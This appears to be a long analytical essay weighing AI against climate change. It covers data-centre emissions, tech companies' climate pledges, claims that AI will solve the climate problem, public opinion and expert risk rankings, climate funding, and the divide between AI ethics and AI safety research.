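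Developers who don't want to wait for a grid connection are building their own gas plants. A data centre in Tennessee installed more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025, then cut back when it got a grid connection. A utility in Louisiana is planning a large gas plant for a Meta data centre, as e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels* reports. Worldwide, developers are planning over 100 gigawatts of gas plants on data-centre sites. Most of these may never be built. When the IEA examined satellite images of 50 gigawatts' worth in February 2026, construction had not started on three-quarters. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030.

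A data centre that needs 1 gigawatt, and runs at 70 per cent of that on average, would emit about 3.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if it were powered by gas turbines that are 40 per cent efficient. That is as much as some 670,000 American cars emit. A developer may choose gas to save two years of waiting, but a gas plant can run for thirty years or more and could outlast every chip in the building.

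Data centres can also delay the closure of old power plants. In 2025 Georgia's main electricity company won permission to keep burning coal into the mid-2030s at a plant it had planned to close by the end of 2028. It expected demand to rise steeply, mostly because of data centres. Such a decision barely changes global emissions, but it undoes years of local progress and exposes the plant's neighbours to its pollution for longer.

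### Company climate pledges

The same growth has set back the technology companies' own climate plans. Google aims for net zero by 2030, but it reported 11.5 million tonnes of emissions for 2024 in the categories its target covers, up 51 per cent since 2019. A single gas-powered data centre like the one above would add more than a quarter to that. According to The Nation (2025), Microsoft pledged to be carbon negative by 2030, meaning it would remove more carbon than it emits, and Amazon pledged net zero by 2040. Microsoft's emissions in its 2024 financial year were 23 per cent above their 2020 level. Amazon emitted 68 million tonnes in 2024, 6 per cent more than the year before, though much of that comes from deliveries rather than computing.

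These totals would be higher if companies counted only the power their buildings physically use. Google's data centres used 27 per cent more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, yet the company reported that emissions from their energy fell by 12 per cent. Accounting rules let a company offset its use with clean power it buys under contract. For example, a company whose data centre runs on gas at night can claim credit for solar power generated elsewhere at noon. The contracts help pay for new wind and solar farms, but they don't make the data centre's own supply clean.

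### The promise of a cure

AI executives seldom deny that data centres cause emissions, but they say AI will more than offset them. Sam Altman wrote in 2024 that triumphs such as "fixing the climate" would eventually become commonplace. The journalist Karen Hao told Drilled, a climate news organisation, that Altman presents AGI to Congress as a magic wand that will solve climate change. Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that he expected AI to improve carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat. Eric Schmidt said, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it."

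In autumn 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* that the world would use "a lot more fossil fuel" in four or five years, but advised anyone who wanted to turn a corner on climate change to "lean into AI". Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026) points out that he didn't commit to an explanation of how this would work, saying the answer could be solar, nuclear, fusion or hydro. Jacobin compares him to the economist William Nordhaus, whose early models implied that heavy spending on preventing climate damage was not worth it because richer descendants could afford the cost. Both leave much of the problem to people with greater means, but Nordhaus at least recommended a carbon tax.

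The bet is less absurd than it sounds when measured in tonnes. If data centres emit 3.8 billion tonnes over ten years, AI could offset that by cutting the world's energy emissions by 1 per cent over the same period, which wouldn't require superintelligence. The greater danger is that governments will believe the promise and do less themselves, a risk that Schmidt's remark in effect defends taking. If they made only nine-tenths of the cuts needed by 2030, the world would emit an extra billion tonnes that year, well over twice the emissions of all its data centres.

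A superintelligence would also face obstacles that have little to do with intelligence. Engineers already know how to make cheap solar panels and batteries, but new projects often have to wait for a grid connection. Spencer and Singh report waits of up to five to ten years in many places, and two to three years for a transformer. These delays are already holding up data centres, and they would hold up an AI's new reactor too, however good its design.

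Hattiangadi and colleagues are therefore right that nobody should count on AGI to meet a target for 2030. But "too late" is too strong, because a machine that made carbon removal cheap in 2045 would still prevent a lot of warming, though it couldn't undo the deaths or the loss of ice sheets that had already happened.

### What existing AI could save

Today's climate applications of AI don't need AGI. The Jakarta Post lists balancing supply and demand on grids with a lot of renewable power, combining satellite and sensor data to track pollution, and modelling the effects of climate change. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast produced ten-day weather forecasts in under a minute on one machine. Better forecasts help grid operators predict how much wind and solar power they will have. Results in materials science have fallen further short of their promise. DeepMind announced the same year that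 its GNoME system had identified about 380,000 stable new crystals, some of which might improve batteries. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found scant evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

Many of the AI systems that save emissions are far smaller than a chatbot. Aczel and colleagues estimate that a typical chatbot query uses about 200 times as much energy as sorting a piece of text, which is what a spam filter does, and that making one short AI video can use up to 200,000 times as much energy as sorting the text. So the AI that saves emissions is often separate from the AI that drives up electricity demand, and a company can't use those savings to justify that demand.

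The IEA estimated in 2025 that existing AI tools could avoid 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2035, about four times the emissions it now expects from data centres. That assumes factories, transport and buildings adopt the tools widely, and the IEA saw no momentum towards this. The same year, Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimated savings of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year by 2035, assuming that AI would get more power out of wind and solar farms and speed up the switch to electric cars. Much of their upper figure depends on AI making alternative proteins good enough for people to give up a lot of their meat and dairy.

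Another popular estimate, that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10 per cent by 2030, comes from a report that Boston Consulting Group wrote with Google and draws on the firm's experience with its clients. According to The Jakarta Post, Ketan Joshi, who researches clean energy and corporate accountability, found that many claims about AI's climate benefits can be traced to case studies by technology companies and other corporations. The claims may still be true, but companies are unlikely to publish case studies of projects that didn't cut emissions.

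The IEA's 2026 figures are for energy rather than emissions. It estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3 per cent of the energy that reaches the world's users, if companies overcome considerable barriers to using them. That would be almost four times what all data centres are likely to use in 2030. Energy companies say that they lack staff with digital skills, and open-data policies cover only 10 per cent of the world's electricity consumption. Eco-Business concludes in its headline that *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

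Savings can also encourage people to use more, which economists call a rebound effect. Suppose AI cuts the fuel a delivery van burns per kilometre by 10 per cent. If cheaper deliveries lead the van to travel 5 per cent further, its fuel use still falls by about 5.5 per cent. If it travels 12 per cent further, its fuel use rises slightly. AI itself is an example. The energy it uses per task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but its total consumption has kept rising because people give it more tasks, and much more demanding ones.

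Rebound can affect the whole economy too. The IEA estimates that if AI speeds up economic growth, it could raise global energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 per cent, which might cancel out the entire 3 per cent saving. The agency adds that energy policy matters much more than this growth effect. Extra demand would do little harm to the climate in a country that ran on clean power, but a lot in one that relied on coal.

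AI's climate benefits could exceed its emissions several times over, but they are far less certain than the emissions because they depend on choices that companies and governments haven't yet made.

### Two reasons to slow down

The emissions are a reason against building more data centres, and people who want more of them should have to show what the new ones are for. But emissions have no bearing on whether anyone can control a superintelligence, and AI that used no energy would be no safer. Pham, writing in Asia Sentinel, calls the physical burden a "fourth dimension" of AI risk, alongside misuse, negligence and loss of control, because it arises even when AI works exactly as people intend. This description is better than one that treats the burden as competing with the other three risks.

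People who fear extinction from AI do not necessarily want the build-out. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt the most dangerous work. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, the historian Nils Gilman recounts the computer scientist Stuart Russell telling him that Amodei and Demis Hassabis had both said in 2026 that they would stop if everyone else agreed to. McKibben still considers the greenhouse effect by far the biggest threat the world has faced, but in *A human environmentalism* he cites both the data centres and the risk of mass death as reasons to "pull the plug" on AI.

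Slowing AI to protect the climate and slowing it for safety would not always require the same policy, however. A rule that every data centre must pay for its own new supply of clean power would satisfy many climate campaigners, but a company could still use that power to build a superintelligence. A treaty that limited only the training of the largest models might prevent the superintelligence, but it would not limit most of AI's electricity use, which goes on serving users. A moratorium on new data centres, which McKibben supports in *My native intelligence considers AI data centers*, would serve both purposes if companies couldn't build in another country instead. It might also hold back some of the AI that helps to cut emissions, though it would hardly affect a weather model that runs on one machine.

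## What has the rivalry done to politics, movements and public opinion?

In late September 2026, world leaders met in New York for the United Nations General Assembly while climate campaigners gathered there for Climate Week. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic two weeks earlier, and his warning was still in the news. Harlan wrote in *The New York Times* that climate activists now had to compete with AI for limited political attention, and that some feared leaders would overlook global warming just as it was getting worse. Leah Stokes complained that AI was taking up all our attention while many people had conveniently forgotten how urgent climate change was. She cited a disaster in Nepal, apparently the collapse of a glacier on the Chinese border, which caused a flood that killed more than 1,300 people, according to KSL's *World leaders in New York to grapple with climate*.

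Climate change still came up in more of the leaders' speeches than AI did. Anews' *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson for the Assembly's president, more than 60 per cent of speakers had mentioned AI and nearly three-quarters had mentioned climate. If those preliminary figures are right, at least a third of the speakers mentioned both. The Assembly also pledged to help countries threatened by rising seas, according to Gearino's *Climate Crisis Is No Longer a ‘Distant Warning,’ UN Leader Says* (2026). But the count of speeches treats every mention alike, including Donald Trump's mockery of climate change, and it doesn't show what newspapers put on their front pages.

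By the end of the month climate campaigners thought AI was drawing attention away from climate change, but at the start of the month a columnist who ranked AI first had made the opposite complaint. The Spectator's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026), published four days before Coxon resigned, described a Russian drone that had attacked a Ukrainian petrol station in July and killed three civilians. People had sent the drone there, but a chip on board had chosen the final target. The columnist wrote that the attack got a few paragraphs in a few places, on a weekend when the media carried multiple stories about heatwaves and, by an admittedly unscientific count, 156 articles about hosepipe bans.

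### What the summits discussed

Trump was due to meet the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington that week. Harlan expected the two leaders, whose countries emit the most greenhouse gases, to discuss AI safety, but thought climate change was unlikely to be on the agenda. Axios reported afterwards that the governments had agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and to further talks on advanced AI.

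In 2014 Barack Obama and Xi jointly announced targets for their countries' emissions. American climate policy has changed since then mainly because the president has, rather than because AI has taken climate's place. Trump calls climate change a hoax and has twice taken the United States out of the Paris Agreement, so he would hardly have raised the subject even if AI had never been invented.

AI also came up in the climate talks more as a polluter than as a competing danger. Murat Kurum, the Turkish environment minister who was to preside over the UN climate conference in November, said in September that its agenda would include AI's growing energy use. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, accused "energy-guzzling" AI of driving up pollution and household bills, and said the industry's leaders were "on thin ice when it comes to license to operate". Helen Clarkson, whose organisation runs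 Climate Week, called AI's environmental footprint "very much a hot topic" in Broadband Breakfast's *Climate Week Talks Balance Hope For Clean Energy Against Uncertainty Over AI* (2026). Sessions on data centres' emissions are still about the climate, though they leave less time for other sources of emissions, such as coal, cars and cattle.

### How opponents of climate policy use the comparison

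Trump told the UN General Assembly that the people now warning about AI had earlier said global warming would kill everyone in 12 years, and that nobody had died. 24 Chasa's *ООН: Изменението на климата е реалност, необходими са спешни действия* (2026), a Bulgarian report on the meeting, quotes the passage. *Competing Climate Visions Clash at UN General Assembly* (Azhar, 2026) notes that Trump argued against both cutting emissions and regulating technology.

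Very little of this is accurate. The 12 years seem to come from a 2018 report by the UN's climate scientists, which found that emissions would have to fall by about 45 per cent by 2030 to hold warming to 1.5°C. It did not predict that everyone would die, and Trump was also wrong to say that nobody has died, since warming is already killing people. Few people who warn about AI have campaigned on the climate. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman, is probably the politician who comes closest to fitting Trump's description. She said in 2019 that the world would end in 12 years if people did not address climate change, though she later said that nobody should have taken the 12 years literally. In March 2026 she announced a bill for a moratorium on AI data centres.

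Trump wants his audience to disbelieve both warnings, but other opponents of climate policy use the warning about AI to discredit the one about the climate. *Why Do Governments Hype the Risk of Climate Change* (Watts Up With That?, 2026), an article on a website that disputes mainstream climate science, claims that national interests lead governments to exaggerate what scientists say about the climate and dismiss what scientists say about AI.

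Both uses should worry people who care about either danger. If voters come to see warnings about AI and climate change as the same kind of claim, a failed prediction about AI could damage trust in climate science. Anyone who says that AI may kill everyone by 2030 is therefore risking climate scientists' credibility as well as their own.

### What voters think

Many American voters fear AI, but few treat it as a political priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27 per cent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2 per cent of voters who thought extinction likely and ranked AI as a top issue. They make up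 roughly 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely, so this group was hardly more likely to prioritise AI than voters in general.

Saying they "don't care" may be unfair. People could answer "likely" without having thought much about it, or believe it but think politicians can't do anything about it. The poll was also taken before the break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, so the 6 per cent may have risen since.

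The wording also makes a big difference. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* cites the data scientist David Shor for a much higher figure, with 64 per cent of voters saying it was very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". The two results don't contradict each other, because someone can agree that AI could pose a threat and still expect humanity to survive it. But quoting only the 64 per cent gives a very different impression of the electorate from quoting only the 6 per cent.

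Concern about climate change in the United States mostly hasn't fallen during the rise of AI, as it should have if AI had driven the climate out of people's minds. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,524 adults between 16 and 22 March, and more than half called climate change a very or moderately big problem, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). Only a quarter thought the world was equipped to deal with it. A month later, *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Kotcher, Rosenthal and Maibach, 2026) found from a sample of 1,068 that 68 per cent of Americans thought global warming was happening and 16 per cent thought it wasn't. Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026) reports another survey from that year, in which worry about the climate was close to its highest level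 on record and 44 per cent of respondents thought the media were underestimating the problem.

Those averages hide a sharp fall in concern among Republicans. Only 6 per cent of them worried a great deal about climate change in 2026, the lowest share in that survey's history, whereas the average among Democrats since 2017 is 69 per cent. YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful* shows that the share of Republicans who expected climate change to do serious damage to the global economy fell from 48 per cent in May 2025 to 29 per cent that December.

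AI probably didn't cause that decline, which came months before the 2026 alarm about AI, in a year when a Republican president was dismantling climate policy and calling the problem a hoax. If fear of AI were displacing concern about climate change, Democrats should also have become less worried, since they read the same headlines.

All these surveys ended before September 2026, so they can't show the effect of Coxon's warning. They also mostly measure belief and worry, and people can worry about AI and climate change at once. Insurance Journal reports that high prices, conflict in the Middle East and AI had pushed climate into the background of the election year, though the public hadn't forgotten it. Zhao (2026), in *Climate change alarms are flashing. Washington isn’t paying attention*, a summary of an E&E News article, attributes politicians' inattention to energy costs and election strategy.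 Politicians who stop talking about climate because energy has become expensive would probably do so even if nobody feared superintelligence.

### How experts rank the two

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting at Davos, asks the same people about both threats. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, published in January 2026, it surveyed more than 1,300 leaders and experts. They estimated how severe the impact of 33 risks would be over two years and over ten, and separately chose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026.

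| Risk | Crisis in 2026 | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 3rd | 4th | 1st |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 8th | 30th | 5th |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th | 2nd | 4th |
| Societal polarisation | 4th | 3rd | 9th |
| Cyber insecurity | 9th | 6th | 8th |

In the same survey, respondents expected AI to do little damage within two years, ranking it 30th among risks, and a great deal within ten, ranking it fifth. The Forum describes AI as "climbing" from one rank to the other, and Sunday Times (2026) writes of the steepest rise of any risk, but the difference is between two time horizons, not two surveys. Over ten years, respondents still ranked three environmental risks above AI: extreme weather, biodiversity loss, and critical change to the Earth's systems, such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

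"Adverse outcomes of AI" also covers far more than runaway AI. The report discusses labour markets, the reliability of information and autonomous weapons. Someone who expects mass unemployment but finds the idea of AI causing extinction ridiculous could rank this risk very high, so the survey can't show whether experts agree with Geoffrey Hinton.

AI ranked eighth for 2026 but 30th over two years because the two rankings used different questions. For 2026, each respondent picked the one risk most likely to cause a crisis, and the 4 per cent who chose AI, about 50 people, were enough to put it in the top ten. Respondents rated every risk for the two-year ranking, so the majority who see little short-term danger from AI outweighed the very worried minority.

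The survey does contain evidence that concern about the climate has fallen. Down To Earth's *Extreme weather events world's most severe long-term risk* (2026) points out that extreme weather had ranked first or second in the two-year outlook for four years running. It has now dropped to fourth. The share of respondents who thought it the most likely cause of a crisis in the coming year fell by six percentage points, to 8 per cent. Respondents also rated every environmental risk as less severe over two years than respondents had the year before, so extreme weather did not drop in the ranking only because other risks rose.

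AI can't have caused much of that fall, since respondents ranked it 30th over the same two years. The risks now ahead of extreme weather are misinformation, polarisation and "geoeconomic confrontation", which means using tariffs, sanctions and similar measures as weapons. Respondents had been watching trade wars, and geoeconomic confrontation rose eight places to the top. Fears of a recession and of inflation also rose eight places each. AI might have contributed a little to the fall by making misinformation cheaper to produce, but that has nothing to do with superintelligence.

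### Where the money has gone

Investors are still funding climate technology despite competition from AI. Venture capital firms put $26 billion into it worldwide in the first half of 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier. The figures come from the finance tracker Currence. *MIT Technology Review* reported them in an article that Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Dominates Climate Week Discussions* (2026) summarises.

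AI is part of the reason, because technology companies are buying clean power for their data centres. But venture investment in low-carbon fuels and in carbon management, which includes capturing and storing carbon dioxide, fell sharply in the same year. AI's demand for power seems to be steering climate investment towards technologies that data centres can use. That would favour geothermal power over machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, which consume electricity but which the world will probably need in large numbers.

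AI did not cause all of that decline. Businesses that remove carbon have few natural customers and depend heavily on government support, which the Trump administration has been cutting. Venture capital, at $26 billion every six months, also makes up less than 3 per cent of the world's climate finance.

Bill Gates looks like the clearest example of a donor who switched from climate change to AI, but the order of events suggests that politics drove his retreat from climate work at least as much as AI did. His climate organisation, Breakthrough Energy, dismissed its American and European policy teams in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, when lobbying Washington for climate laws must have looked close to hopeless. Gates published a long essay on climate change in 2025 and another on the dangers of AI in August 2026.

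Climate funders can also put money into AI that is meant to serve climate goals. In 2024 the Bezos Earth Fund, which Amazon's founder set up with a pledge of $10 billion, offered up to $100 million for projects that use AI to help with climate change and nature. Whether this is a loss for the climate depends on whether the projects work better than what the fund would otherwise have paid for.

The shift inside technology companies is easier to see. In 2020 Google set out to run entirely on carbon-free energy by 2030. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the plan a moonshot and said that floods in Chennai, where he grew up, had made climate change feel much closer to him. Google still has the plan, but its emissions have kept rising as it builds data centres. Here AI has taken priority over the climate because of the race to sell it, not because of fear of it. A company that had taken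 the extinction warnings more seriously might have built fewer data centres.

### Ethics and safety researchers

The rivalry over priorities also exists within AI research. People who work on "AI ethics" mostly study present harms such as discrimination, while those who work on "AI safety" mostly study how to keep powerful systems under control. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two groups work together. They took 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

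They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. The rate was 73.5 per cent among collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2 per cent among those involving an ethics researcher. These figures imply that of every 100 collaborations, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 joined one of each. About 49 would have been mixed if people had chosen partners without regard to field, so the two fields are divided but far from completely separate.

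Some of the paper's other claims are weaker. Roytburg and Miller call the links between the fields fragile because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the two. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53 per cent. In most sciences a few people write papers with many others, and that explains nearly all of the concentration. Their own table also doesn't support their claim that removing these authors breaks the connections much faster than it would in a random network. With 50 leading authors removed, the share was 13 per cent in the real network and 14 per cent in the shuffled one.

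More than half of the researchers in the network had published on both subjects, judging by the keywords in their papers, so the typical researcher who keeps publishing in this area isn't a partisan of either camp. The percentages for collaboration add up only if Roytburg and Miller left out the researchers who had published on both or assigned each of them to a side. The study also counts only co-authorship, so a safety researcher who reads and cites work on discrimination every week but never writes a paper with anyone who does it would look completely isolated.

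In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and argues that safety has overshadowed ethics. Safety rose from 0.5 per cent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, and overtook ethics by 1,282 papers to 1,213. But ethics stayed at roughly 5 to 7 per cent throughout, while the conferences nearly tripled in size, so the number of ethics papers almost quadrupled. If safety displaced other research, it was mostly research on neither subject.

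Hardly any of the new safety papers at the conferences are about human extinction. Nearly three-quarters concern how to interpret what happens inside a model, how to attack a model to find its weaknesses, or how to train it to behave. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers deal mainly with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. That count probably understates the interest in catastrophe, since many people study the inside of models because they fear a superintelligence, and AI companies often publish such work on their own websites.

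Silva's strongest evidence is that eight of the 2,182 safety abstracts mention race and none names Black communities. Silva admits that this is partly because the study classed most work on social bias as ethics from the start. But that doesn't explain everything. Several papers found that filters meant to remove toxic language, or training meant to improve a model's behavior, harmed people from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers presented this harm as a matter of ethics even though a safety measure caused it. Most AI companies' safety frameworks make the same distinction, setting thresholds for biological weapons and loss of control but none for discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions.

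### Are there two separate publics?

The philosopher Eric Schliesser thinks a similar gap separates people who fear climate change from people who fear AI. In *Existential Risks in an Age of Science* (2026), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, he describes two "apocalyptic sensibilities" held by almost completely distinct groups of scientifically literate people. He suspects that because the groups overlap so little, fear for the climate has come to seem left-wing or centrist and fear of AI right-wing and libertarian, though he doesn't think these political associations are fixed.

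People who fear AI talk about "alignment" with human values, but Schliesser argues that the climate movement has struggled for decades because people disagree about who should pay, how much risk is tolerable and what kind of society to leave behind. An AI that did exactly what people wanted would run into the same disagreements. He finds it ominous that so few people who worry about AI seem curious about why climate politics went badly.

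He offers no data for this observation, and it is truer of activists than of everyone else. If 64 per cent of voters think AI could threaten humanity's survival and more than half of adults think climate change is a fairly big problem, at least 14 per cent or so must think both, and the true figure is probably much higher. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream public opinion shifts* (2026) reports that Americans aged 18 to 24 are more likely than older people both to call AI a risk and to name climate change as the country's most important health issue. These may not be the same young people, but the pattern doesn't suggest that the two concerns belong to entirely separate groups.

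Some people who focus on AI also take climate change seriously. *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points*, a post on an online forum mostly about AI, describes dangers such as the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet. It also raises the questions of what happens if AGI comes late and climate disasters come early, or if governments hold AI back and climate change remains hard to solve. These are good questions for anyone who expects AI to solve climate change.

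Being on the left or right also doesn't predict very well who dismisses the AI warnings. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering to capture its regulators. Richard Seymour, a radical writer, calls such warnings corporate hype in *Jacobin*. *The Nation* agrees with much of this, and argues that the killer robots are already here and that people should stop speculating about an apocalypse and look at what armies are doing with machines that obey them. It cites a 2024 report by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham that Israel's army used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. *The Spectator*'s columnist had started from similar evidence, a machine choosing whom to attack, but concluded that AI was the greatest threat to mankind.

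### Where campaigners meet

Bill McKibben has done more than most to bring the two causes together. In his October 2026 newsletter, most of his case against AI was unrelated to carbon. He argued that AI threatens people's jobs and takes much of the meaning out of being human, because struggling against our limits is what defines us. He compared this to the sadness he felt in 1989, when he wrote that people had changed the weather and left no place on Earth truly wild. He also argued that solving climate change doesn't require smarter machines, because he thinks the remaining barriers are far more political than technological.

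An AI developer could accept that and reply that people also need new medicines. McKibben doubts that we need to develop those faster either, though many patients would disagree with him.

Most of the cooperation has been local and much more practical. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a plan for a huge data centre after residents objected to the water and electricity it would use. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted 142 groups fighting such plans in 24 American states, and estimated that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Just over half of the politicians who had publicly opposed a project were Republicans. That December, more than 200 environmental and community groups asked Congress for a national moratorium, and Ocasio-Cortez announced her bill three months later. According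 to a headline in The Nation, several Democrats who hope to run for president in 2028 are taking up the cause.

Rising electricity bills explain a lot of this. Mar Zepeda of the Climate Justice Alliance, a coalition of local groups, told KSL that her bill had gone up by $200 in a month. Jennifer Morgan, a former German climate negotiator and head of Greenpeace, said that the issue reaches people who don't worry much about climate change because it concerns fairness and construction near their homes. Polling supports her view. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports that, in a 2025 survey, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about the environmental impact of every industry listed, but the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points.

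These coalitions may not last. A family that wants lower bills may be content if the developer builds its own gas plant, but a climate campaigner would hate that. If a town's opposition only moves a data centre from Arizona to Texas, global emissions may not fall, and someone who fears superintelligence gains almost nothing.

Morgan also sees a danger in the climate movement's turn against AI. She said that in some ways people at climate talks now vilify AI more than the fossil fuel industry, which "has always been good at deflection". AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* reports that 41 per cent of Americans in the 2025 survey were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, compared with 29 per cent for meat production and 23 per cent for air travel. Yet aircraft emit far more carbon dioxide than data centres. A movement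 that followed public concern would spend more effort on data centres than on flights, and fossil fuel companies would have little reason to oppose that.
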